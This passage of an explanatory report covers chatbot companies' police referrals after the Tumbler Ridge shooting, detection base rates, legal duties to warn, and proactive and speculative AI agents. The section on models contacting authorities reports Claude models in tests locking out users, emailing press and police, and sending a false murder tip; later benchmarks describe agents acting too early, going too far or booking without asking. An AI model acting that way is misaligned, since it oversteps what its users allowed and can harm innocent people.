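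Under the new rule, O'Leary wrote, "we would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement". She said only that the rule changed "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked for the exact date. "Several months" before late February probably means before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new rule to the accounts it had already banned and referred this one before the attack. A company that lowers its threshold for referrals should review its old cases, at least the recent ones.

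### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI acknowledges that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account but did not call the police, and that it missed the second account. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April. Who decided not to call the police, and why, is in dispute.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman that month. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty more complaints, filed on 2 September by people who had been at the school during the shooting. The new complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but were overruled by the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they think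 are true but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. The province accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). It wants compensation for the emergency response and the town's recovery, and a court order changing how the company handles threats of violence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province relies on whistleblowers and the Wall Street Journal's reporting for its allegation that Altman and other senior executives rejected the safety team's advice.

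The province also asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). A call to the RCMP, Canada's national police force, might have prevented it, depending on what officers would have found in June 2025 and what the law would have let them do. Outsiders also can't easily judge how alarming the conversations were. The province's attorney general says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

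Knowing the outcome makes the decision look worse than it may have looked at the time, just as a storm warning tool looks good when researchers test it only on a storm that struck. Judging the old threshold fairly requires knowing how many other users OpenAI banned for violent conversations without referring them to the police, and how many of them later hurt someone.

Even without those figures, requiring an attack to be imminent is a problem. The evidence at Tumbler Ridge came about eight months before the attack, which would have given police plenty of time to investigate but also made an imminent attack hard to see. Waiting for a firmer sign can be the best choice, as in the worked example at the start of this report, but only if whoever is waiting will see that sign. By banning the account, OpenAI cut off its most obvious source of further evidence. A company that bans a user without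 calling the police has in effect made its final decision, unless it can recognise the user if they return.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's current procedure. Automated systems flag possible violations, and trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, including the user's pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

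On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the company made roughly one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users over the quarter.

OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but there is little evidence to check this claim against. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

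It did link to two news reports, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about attacking the police and killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

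The referral in the Brazilian case may well have saved a child's life, but it isn't evidence that the third quarter's referrals worked. The suspect had been detained for 54 days by 13 August, so his detention began around 20 June, before the quarter started. The case also shows that a referral can lead to weeks of detention for someone whom no court has convicted.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to any particular figures. The most useful data would be how many users reviewers considered referring to the police, how many they referred, and what the police found in each case.

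### Anthropic's reports to police

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reported at least three users since August 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the first case, based on a report in the San Francisco Standard, a local newspaper. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) covers the second case, and *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) covers the third.

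| | San Francisco, August | Florida, September | South Korea, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the user wrote | Had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target | Would "shoot up" a sheriff's office; a day later, had a new gun | Would blow up Anthropic's headquarters |
| What followed | No arrest or charge by 4 September | Arrest at home and a felony charge | Police visit eight days later; no explosives found |
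| The user's explanation | Was joking | Uses AI like a "diary" | Was angry at Claude's answers and swore at it "as a joke" |

The explanations are weak evidence, because someone who had meant the threat would probably say the same. Police in South Korea had better evidence because they looked for explosives in the man's apartment, with a tactical unit on standby. They found none and closed the investigation on the spot, but they are still considering whether a threat made only to a chatbot can be a crime. The Florida charge is for a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism.

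All three users stated a threat outright. Software can easily find such messages, but people also write them when they are angry and have no plan. Someone with a plan may never announce it, and might only ask questions that look odd when read together. A system that is good at catching outright threats may not be much use for finding these users.

In two of the three cases, the threats were against Anthropic. The danger was real. Brinsa notes that days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But a company loses much more by ignoring a threat to its own staff than by ignoring a threat to a school, so it has a reason to set a lower threshold for reporting threats against itself than threats against others. Anthropic has not published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether it does this.

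The San Francisco report was also slow. The user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the police at nine the following Tuesday. A spokesperson said the safeguards had worked "as intended". If Anthropic believed that a man with a rifle meant to kill its employees, more than three days is a long time to wait, and a review process that stops for the weekend would handle urgent threats poorly.

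The journalist Daniel Boguslaw reports that Anthropic then refused to show the police the messages, citing its own policy. This protects some of the user's privacy but also harms the user, because officers can't recognise a joke in a conversation they can't read. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer similarly complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If a company names someone to the police, it seems fairer to hand over the surrounding conversation as well.

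### Looking for 100 people among a billion

A hypothetical example shows how hard the task is. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack in a given year. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the planners and only 0.01% of everyone else, which would be extraordinarily accurate for software that judges intentions from text. It would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged users would be planning an attack.

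Reporting all of them to the police would be absurd, so the outcome depends on how well the reviewers identify the real planners. Suppose they recognise 80% of the 90 real planners whose cases reach them, or 72 people.

| Group | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share who are planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 100 | 1 billion | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
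| Referred, if reviewers wrongly pass 1% | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Referred, if reviewers wrongly pass 0.1% | 72 | 100 | 42% |

For half of the referrals to be right, reviewers could wrongly refer only 72 of the 100,000 cases, or about one in 1,400. The reviews would be affordable, since at 15 minutes each they would take about 25,000 hours a year, enough to occupy 12 or 13 people. But it is hard to be that accurate about strangers when the only evidence is what they typed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an error rate for its reviewers.

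Whether 6.7% is high enough depends on what the police do next. If stopping one attack is worth 100 needless home visits, the cost-loss rule justifies a visit at any probability above 1%. A raw flag from the detector is far below this threshold, while a referral at 6.7% is well above it. If a visit would stop only half of the attacks, the threshold doubles to 2%, which the referral still exceeds. But about 14 of every 15 people visited would be innocent, so the same evidence couldn't justify an arrest, let alone 54 days in custody.

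Police can also learn things that reviewers can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before. A records check burdens an innocent person much less than a visit from officers, so it makes sense to start with the check. The check would work like the readiness trigger that started the phone calls before the Jamuna flood.

OpenAI's recent pace of about 800 referrals a year happens to be close to the 1,072 in the third row of the table, but we can't infer from this how many of the 800 are right.

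### When the model itself contacts the authorities

In the cases so far, software flagged the conversation and people decided whether to call the police. A model that can send email could contact the police without a person making that decision. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that the model frequently took drastic steps in test scenarios where it came across serious wrongdoing by its user, had access to a command line, and had instructions along the lines of "take initiative". These steps could include locking the user out of systems or emailing the press and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if someone gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

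*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, October 2026) describes similar behavior in more recent models. According to the Anthropic report it covers, Claude models sent the police a false tip and filed visa forms during tests.

Letting the model decide whether to report someone to the police is much riskier than letting it flag cases for human review. In the example above, all 100,000 of the detector's mistakes would become police reports without the reviewers. A model working inside one company also sees only the files and messages people give it, and it can't call a colleague to ask whether the accounts look strange for an innocent reason. Anyone who learned what triggers a report could plant evidence to get someone else reported. Human informants can be fooled this way too, but the same trick would work on every copy of a model.

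Developers have told their models not to report users to the police. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic allows that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders might be right in principle. But it asks Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, its public rules for model behaviour, likewise told models not to adopt whistleblowing or vigilantism as a goal of their own.

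These rules seem right for now. They do little harm in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the company already had a way to bring the conversation to a person's attention. They could do more harm when a model discovers a crime by the people who would review its report, such as when a firm hides deaths in a drug trial. An outside body that accepted concerns from models would deal with some of those cases, and its staff would check each concern before anyone acted on it or contacted the police.

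### Should the threshold be lower?

One argument for a lower threshold is that nobody can undo a school shooting, while a mistaken police visit may be over in an hour. People who plan attacks also rarely tell a chatbot their target, means and timing, so a rule that requires all three will miss most of them. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, says companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the people who oversee these safety systems are the ones who make money from them. He wants the law to require reports of violent threats.

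A company deciding how much lower to go can easily make a mistake if it looks only at the overall share of its referrals that are right. Suppose OpenAI's engineers make the invented detector more sensitive, so that it catches 95 of the 100 planners but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, or 500,000 people. With the same reviewers, who recognise 80% of planners and wrongly pass 1% of the others, the company now refers 76 planners and 5,000 innocent people. About 1.5% of the referrals are right, which is still above the 1% threshold for a visit. But the change has added only 4 planners, along with 4,000 innocent people. Only 0.1% of these extra referrals are right, so the change isn't worth making.

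Privacy is the most familiar objection. A company that looks for dangerous users has to scan everyone else's conversations too, and people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Boguslaw also objects to what he calls a "pre-crime" approach at Anthropic, whose security staff track protests near its executives as well as threats against them. Tracking a planned protest so that an executive can use another door is ordinary security work, but it would be much worse if the same staff started treating opposition to AI as a warning sign when reading private chats.

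Wrongful police visits are the easiest harm to count. The Korean case was mild because the police left after finding nothing. A visit can go badly if officers expect an armed man, and a visit from uniformed police can itself harm the person visited, as it did Robert McDaniel in Chicago.

Reporting may also stop some users from confiding in ChatGPT. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may say nothing, and then ChatGPT can't try to calm them or direct them to a crisis line, as OpenAI trains it to do. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. It would be worth measuring, because if chatbots talk many people out of violence, even a small drop in candour could cancel the benefit of police referrals.

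The same fear would also make referrals less accurate. People planning an attack have the strongest reason to learn about referrals and keep quiet, or to use a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can read the conversation, but those who joke or vent don't think of themselves as suspects and will carry on. If half of the planners in the invented example stopped writing about their plans, the company would refer 36 planners along with the same 1,000 innocent people, and the share of correct referrals would fall from 6.7% to 3.5%. Each well-publicised arrest probably lowers that share a little further.

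Some of the disagreement goes away if companies have options other than banning a user or calling the police. OpenAI now plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when a user fixates on violence, and may pause the account if this keeps happening, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Since July, it has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In April, it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact whom the company could notify if the user seems to need support. A mistaken message to a parent or friend is embarrassing, but it doesn't send armed officers to the user's home, so these steps can reasonably have a much lower threshold than a police referral. They can also produce new information, since a parent may know whether there is a gun in the house.

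The lawsuits may push companies to report too many users. Earthquake agencies are embarrassed more by a false alarm than by a miss, but OpenAI now has more to lose from a miss, which has brought it dozens of lawsuits and a public apology. A needless referral takes only a few hours of staff time, and the person the police visit bears the rest of the harm. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore refer people on evidence too weak to justify a visit.

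### Is there a legal duty to warn?

In February 2026, Canada's privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police, according to Global News. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said several AI safety bills were in preparation but gave no date. Eby wants a national standard that sets a minimum threshold for reporting for every company. A common standard would at least stop companies from competing for users by promising to report less.

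In the United States, people generally have no duty to protect others from a third person's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976. A student had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist had told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational, so reporting a threat to the police may not prevent an attack.

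A chatbot company differs from a therapist in ways that matter for such a duty. A therapist has met the patient, is trained to assess them, and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. But its staff had singled out this account and read the conversations, and the plaintiffs say trained investigators judged the threat to be real. A duty that began only once a human reviewer reached that conclusion would be much narrower than a duty to find every dangerous user. Lee (2026) calls the province's legal theory new and the obstacles real in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*.

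Companies are allowed to report users. US law lets communications providers disclose messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic's privacy policy is somewhat broader, covering disclosures "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property.

The European Union comes closer to a duty to report. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if the crime is only likely to happen. Lawmakers wrote the article for services that store what users upload, and it is less clear how it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

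American law already requires online companies to report images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. But an image of abuse is itself evidence of a crime, while a violent conversation is usually only a reason to suspect that a crime may follow. If lawmakers extended the rule to violent threats and punished companies for every one they failed to report, companies would be safest forwarding nearly everything their software flagged. In the invented example, the police would get 100,000 reports a year about harmless people and would have to find the 90 planners themselves.

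## Assistants and software agents that act before being asked

AI assistants routinely act on small predictions. An assistant may read an email that proposes a meeting and offer to add it to the calendar, or warn a user that their passport will expire before a trip. Researchers call such assistants proactive. As with a sepsis alert, the person who benefits from a correct prediction is also the one harmed by a mistake, though here the harm is usually a moment's distraction.

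Software agents also act early in a way that users rarely see, known as speculative action. While an agent waits for a slow step to finish, a faster model predicts the result, and the agent starts the next step based on that prediction. It keeps that work only if the prediction was right.

Several large companies now offer proactive assistants to the public. RTL's *ChatGPT Dots, Meta Muse, Claude Duet* (2026) names those three and Grok Bot as rivals for people's everyday tasks, and *Agentes de IA proactivos* (Iglesias, 2026) also covers Hark and Google's CC. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) reports that Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, but thinks most people "have absolutely no idea what to do with" such assistants.

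### Silence, a question or an act

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read the email a Microsoft Outlook user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

Let b be the benefit of acting when the user wants the help, and c the harm of acting when the user doesn't. The cost-loss rule, with b as L − C and c as C, then says that acting beats doing nothing if

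p > c/(b + c).

The option to ask first can raise the probability at which an assistant should act on its own. Suppose that sending a meeting invitation saves the user 60 seconds if it was wanted and takes 90 seconds to put right if it wasn't. Sending it is then better than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants it is above 60%. Asking first saves 40 seconds if the user says yes and wastes 5 if the user says no, so asking is better than doing nothing above 11%, and sending is better than asking only above 81%. An assistant that compares sending only with doing nothing will therefore send invitations between 60% and 81%, when it should ask.

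*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to current AI agents, which can stay silent, ask, assist or act. In its framework, the value of staying silent includes the value of being able to act later on better information. A question gives useful information only if some answer would change what the agent does next. The paper also treats permission as a requirement that no expected benefit can outweigh. An agent without permission to spend money can't buy a ticket, however sure it is that the user wants one, and it can't infer that permission from the user's behaviour.

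A reminder the user has set up is not proactive by their definition, because the user has already decided what will happen and when. This excludes the morning briefing that Schwartz set up with ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks in *I asked ChatGPT to brief me every morning* (2026). The distinction is useful because it separates the user's scheduling mistakes, which are easy to correct, from the assistant's badly timed guesses.

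### How often the help is unwanted

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang et al., 2024) introduced ProactiveBench, the first widely used test of proactive assistants. It gives a model 233 events from real people's computer use, and the model either suggests a task or suggests nothing. A second model, trained on human judgements, decides whether the user would have accepted the suggestion. The false-alarm rate was 52% for GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-4o mini, which offered help even when someone had only switched between programs.

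The false-alarm rate here is the share of all suggestions that the judge rejected. This is broader than elsewhere in this report because it includes poor suggestions to people who did need help.

Newer models do better on the same test, but by less than their progress elsewhere might suggest. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 41% for GPT-5.4 and 34% for Claude Opus 4.7, where lower is better. Training aimed at the problem can help more. *PRISM* (2026) reports 23%, compared with 50% for the best model that Lu and colleagues trained.

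Liu and colleagues also tried having a separate, very small model decide when the assistant should speak. It estimates the probability that help is needed, runs the language model if that probability is at least 0.5, and passes on a list of the files and web pages that seem relevant. With this setup, GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate fell from 41% to 37%. The list seems to have mattered more than the timing. Across 14 language models, the combined score for precision and recall fell by 3 points when the researchers let the language model speak at every event, and by 9 when they replaced the list with random entries.

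The small model's probabilities were also badly calibrated, differing from the true frequency by an average of 34 percentage points, or 23 after a standard correction. One likely reason is that help was warranted in 88% of its training examples, while the judge found it warranted in only about 34% of the test events. The model's threshold of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean an even chance that the user wants help, and such a number needs checking before it goes into the formula above.

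Step-by-step reasoning can make a model less restrained. In an example from *ProAgentBench* (2026), someone has several browser tabs open. When the model answered directly, it correctly predicted that the person needed no help. When it reasoned step by step, it treated the tabs as a possible sign of information overload and predicted that the person did need help.

#### Too early and too much

In a more recent test, *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 human experts graded 8,000 responses from ten models. The models had to search a fictional person's emails, calendar and files before deciding whether to help. For example, a calendar entry for a trip might justify a reminder to buy supplies but not give the agent permission to buy them.

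The experts rejected 3,575 responses, and in 61% of these the model had acted too early or gone too far. The table compares four of the ten models.

| Model | Stayed silent | Acted too early | Went too far | Wrongly stayed silent | Acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30% | 11% | 7% | 7% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 11% | 8% | 7% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 25% | 20% | 0% | 55% |
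| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 26% | 15% | 0.1% | 52% |

The two best models stayed silent in almost a third of cases, and silence was correct in about three quarters of those. By staying silent, they also missed some people who needed help. Qwen had no such misses because it almost never stayed silent, so a developer who counted only misses would have chosen it over the two better models.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants with simulated users who can accept or refuse their proposals. Gemini 3 Flash made a proposal in 19% of turns, and the users accepted 67% of its proposals. The model completed 42% of the tasks on average, but only 16% of them in all four attempts.

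Everyday use is harder than these tests because people don't need help most of the time. Liu and colleagues mention a desktop assistant that checks every 15 seconds, which is 1,920 times in an eight-hour day. Suppose its user wants help at 10 of those checks. Even if the assistant offers help at all 10 and at only 2% of the others, it will make about 38 unwanted offers, or about four in five of its total.

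#### How far the user wants it to go

Even when an assistant does the right task, it may go further than the user wanted. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, in which an agent works with a simulated user for seven to ten simulated days. The agent can prepare an action quietly, suggest it or carry it out. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it chose the level of action that the user preferred only 52% of the time.

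The researchers also showed 30 people week-long records of an agent's behaviour. In one, a student tells the agent to always ask before adding a review session to the calendar. It asks on Tuesday, but on Thursday it adds a session without asking, at a free time and with no mistakes. After lapses like this, people's trust fell by an average of 1.9 points on a five-point scale, and it rose by only 1.3 when the agent went back to behaving as they wanted. AI judges' trust ratings hardly reflected such lapses and depended mostly on how well the agent did the work. Developers who use AI judges to decide when an assistant should act without asking may therefore let it do so too often.

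Timing mattered as much. People accepted only 27% of offers of correct help when the help competed with what they were doing, but 98% of offers to do the work overnight, even if they would have to correct it in the morning. One of the simulated agents works out a flight rebooking during the night, asks for approval at breakfast, and then books. This seems a sensible default because the agent does most of the work early but waits for the user's approval before taking the only step that is hard to undo.

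### Starting work on a guess

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, wanted to make agents faster, since a game of chess between two strong models can take an hour. They pair a slow, reliable model with a quick one that guesses what the slow one will do. In chess, it works like this:

1. The player whose turn it is sends the board to GPT-5, set to reason at length.
2. Meanwhile, a copy of GPT-5 that reasons only briefly guesses the three likeliest moves.
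3. The opponent starts to work out a reply to each of the three.
4. When the real move arrives, the program compares it with the guesses.
5. If one matches, the opponent keeps that reply, which is already under way, and drops the others. If none matches, it drops all three and starts again.

A guess affects the board only after the real move confirms it. Over five runs of 30 steps, one of the three guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and the method reduced the running time by 19.5%.

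The saving is much smaller than the hit rate partly because the program makes no new guesses during a step that it started early, so two successes can't come in a row. If h is the share of steps that start early and p is the chance of a right guess, then h = p × (1 − h), which gives

h = p/(1 + p).

If each guess has a 0.547 chance (p) of being right, about 35% of steps start early. This would save about 35% of the time if guesses were instant and all steps took equally long. In practice, guessing takes time, and a right guess saves little when the reply is easy. Perfect guesses could save at most half the time, though guessing several steps ahead would raise that limit.

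Ye and colleagues also tried the method in an online shop, where the program guesses the customer's request and looks up the order while the customer is still typing. It predicted between 22% and 38% of the lookups it needed. For questions that needed several Wikipedia searches, it predicted up to 46% with three guesses.

A wrong guess in these examples only wastes some computing, so a fairly low hit rate is good enough, though the waste still adds up. In chess, the version that used the least computing pursued a guess only when it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, and it saved more time than always pursuing the best one or two guesses.

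The paper's fourth example does act before confirmation. A quick model changes a Linux setting every second, while a slower one takes 10 to 15 seconds to choose a better value. Slow responses took about 38 milliseconds with both models and 54 with the slower model alone. Acting early is safe here because each new value replaces the last, so a bad value lasts only seconds.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to programming, where a single test can take minutes. It runs the guessed steps in isolated copies of the agent's files and merges the results in their original order, only after checking each one. On a set of 100 programming tasks, it worked 1.31 times as fast, taking about a quarter less time.

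### What a discarded guess leaves behind

Computer processors have acted on predictions for decades. When a program reaches a decision that depends on slow data, the processor guesses the outcome, continues working, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. For years, engineers treated the discarded work as if it had never happened. In January 2018, researchers revealed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors that let attackers learn secrets from that work.

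Suppose a program checks whether a request is within its permitted area of memory before reading anything. An attacker first sends many valid requests, so the processor starts to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then sends a forbidden request. Acting on the wrong prediction, the processor reads a secret value and uses it to choose which of 256 other locations to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the secret and undoes every change the program could see, but the loaded location stays in a small, fast memory called the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 locations, and the fast one reveals the secret.

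An agent's guesses can leave traces in the same way. Suppose an assistant guesses that its user is about to resign and searches the employer's website for the notice period. If the guess is wrong, the assistant can delete the result, but the employer's server may still have a record of the search. A step that only reads information is therefore harmless to repeat but may still reveal the guess to others. A quick response can also reveal a prediction, as when a chess player's instant reply shows that the player expected the move.

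Researchers have mostly worked on the more obvious traces of early action, such as changed files and sent messages. *AOSpec* (2026) uses sandboxes that can reverse changes to files and running programs, and never starts early on anything a sandbox can't contain. *Atomix* (2026) holds back irreversible effects until the agent has settled on a plan, and tries to compensate for reversible ones if the agent drops the plan. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) allows early starts on steps that only read data or that give the same final result when repeated, but never on sending an email or charging a card, whatever the expected benefit.

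A flat ban like that is stricter than the cost-loss rule, which would allow an irreversible step if the guess were good enough, but a simulation in *SPECMEM* (2026) suggests that the ban causes little delay. In streams of 400 tool calls, an agent that ran every guess it had accepted took 124 wrong irreversible actions. A rule that blocked early starts on any tool labelled as having irreversible effects prevented all of them. It delayed about 41 correctly guessed calls and still allowed about 214 safe early starts. Using the model's confidence as the test reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. The rule does depend on accurate labels, because it won't block a tool whose irreversible effects are missing from its label.

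### Which actions an agent can take back

Undoing an action is easiest when nobody outside has seen it or relied on it.

| Action | What undoing it requires | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft a message | Deleting the draft | Usually nothing |
| Reserve a refundable seat | Cancelling before the deadline | A fee, or another traveller who was turned away |
| Send a message | The recipient's cooperation | The recipient's knowledge of what it said |
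| Pay | A refund from the seller or the bank | Fees, and days without the money |
| Delete a file | A backup or a recycle bin | The loss of any changes since the backup |

How easily an agent can undo an action depends largely on the service's design. If an email program waits 30 seconds before sending a message, the agent can undo sending as easily as drafting during that time. A deleted file is easy to restore while it stays in a bin for a month, but impossible to restore if the service has no bin.

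Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on how often agents take irreversible actions. The company had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents its customers built. Of these calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, about 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way.

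The 0.8% is weak reassurance because an agent may make hundreds of calls in one job. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of jobs with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible call. But these calls probably cluster in certain jobs, so most jobs would have none and some would have many. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, and the data end in early 2026, before most of the assistants named above became popular. An assistant that handles someone's email and shopping would presumably have a much higher share of irreversible calls. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit.

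People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

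Relying on users to interrupt an agent is probably right for actions they can reverse, but an interruption comes too late once an email has gone out. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, asking before each of them would mean one question for every 125 calls. That is a small burden, and people are more likely to read rare questions than frequent ones.

Developers' rules also favor checking with the user before risky actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what users want. In its constitution for Claude, the company advises that stopping for confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told models to limit side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. When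 OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent that year, it said the agent would ask before actions with real consequences, such as purchases.

These rules rely heavily on the model to judge which actions are serious. A rule tied to each tool, like the one in *SPECMEM*, is more predictable. The two work well together, because the model can consider details that a tool's label doesn't cover, such as an ordinary calendar invitation going to a journalist.

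### A flight that may be cancelled

Suppose an agent predicts a 30% chance that its user's flight home tomorrow will be cancelled. The agent can do nothing, hold a refundable seat on a later flight, or buy a cheaper nonrefundable seat. The table gives the extra cost of each choice in dollars, including the hotel and lost work if the user is stranded.

| Choice | If the flight is cancelled | If it leaves | Average cost at 30% |
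| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 400 | 0 | 120 |
| Hold a refundable seat | 100 | 10 | 37 |
| Buy a fixed seat | 60 | 150 | 123 |

Holding the refundable seat is clearly best, and it beats doing nothing whenever the chance of cancellation is above about 3%. Buying the nonrefundable seat beats doing nothing only if that chance is above 31%, and beats holding the refundable seat only if it is above 78%. The same forecast therefore justifies holding the refundable seat but not buying the nonrefundable one, mostly because the user can't get the $150 back.

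The agent could also ask the user. Suppose that being stranded would cost half of all users $700, because they have something important to get back for, and the other half $100. The agent can't tell which kind of user it has, so it uses the average of $400. Asking takes attention worth $5, and there is a 20% chance that the user won't answer before the seats are gone.

If only fixed seats are left, asking is the best choice. Users with $700 at stake tell the agent to buy, the others tell it not to, and the average cost is about $90, compared with $120 for doing nothing. If refundable seats are available, asking first raises the average cost from $37 to about $56, because the answer changes little and the delay may lose the seat. The agent should then hold the seat and tell the user afterward if it already has permission to make refundable bookings; otherwise, it has to ask first.

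### When every passenger has an agent

The calculation assumes that one agent's choice doesn't affect anyone else. Suppose all 150 passengers on the flight have similar agents that see the same forecast, and later flights have 60 free seats. Holding a seat is worthwhile for every agent, so they take all 60 within seconds and 90 passengers get nothing. If the flight leaves as planned, which has a 70% chance of happening, the agents have kept 60 seats from other travellers when their own passengers didn't need them, and the airline may get the seats back too late to sell.

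The agents also have a reason to act on weaker and weaker forecasts. A single agent might sensibly wait an hour for a better forecast, but when 149 others may act first, an agent that waits will probably find no seat. The prediction that seats will run out is therefore self-fulfilling, like the forecast of a bank run. If all the agents hold seats as soon as the chance of cancellation passes 3%, the flight will still leave normally about 97% of the time.

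Allocating seats by speed also gives some to passengers who gain nothing from them, and a better forecast would not fix this. The new fare costs $100. If the flight is cancelled, a seat therefore saves $600 for a passenger who would otherwise lose $700, but nothing for one who would otherwise lose $100. If the quickest agents get the 60 seats regardless of need, about 30 go to passengers who gain nothing, and the total saving is about $18,000. Giving all 60 to passengers with $700 at stake would save $36,000.

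Airlines would probably respond by charging more for refundable bookings. If the fee for cancelling rose from $10 to $60, an agent would hold a seat only when the chance of cancellation was above 17%, which would prevent many needless bookings. But the higher fee would also make bookings more expensive to reverse for everyone, including people whose agents had never made needless ones.

Airlines could instead sell a conditional reservation, which gives the passenger a seat on the later flight only if the first one is cancelled. Agents could then act at any time without taking seats off the market, and passengers with more at stake could pay for a higher place in the queue. A company that runs agents for many passengers could also limit how many seats they hold at once, but it would need to see all their bookings together. HALO and Proactivity-Gym test each assistant with one user at a time,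 so they can't show whether an assistant causes this kind of crowding.

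## How to test a system whose actions change the outcome

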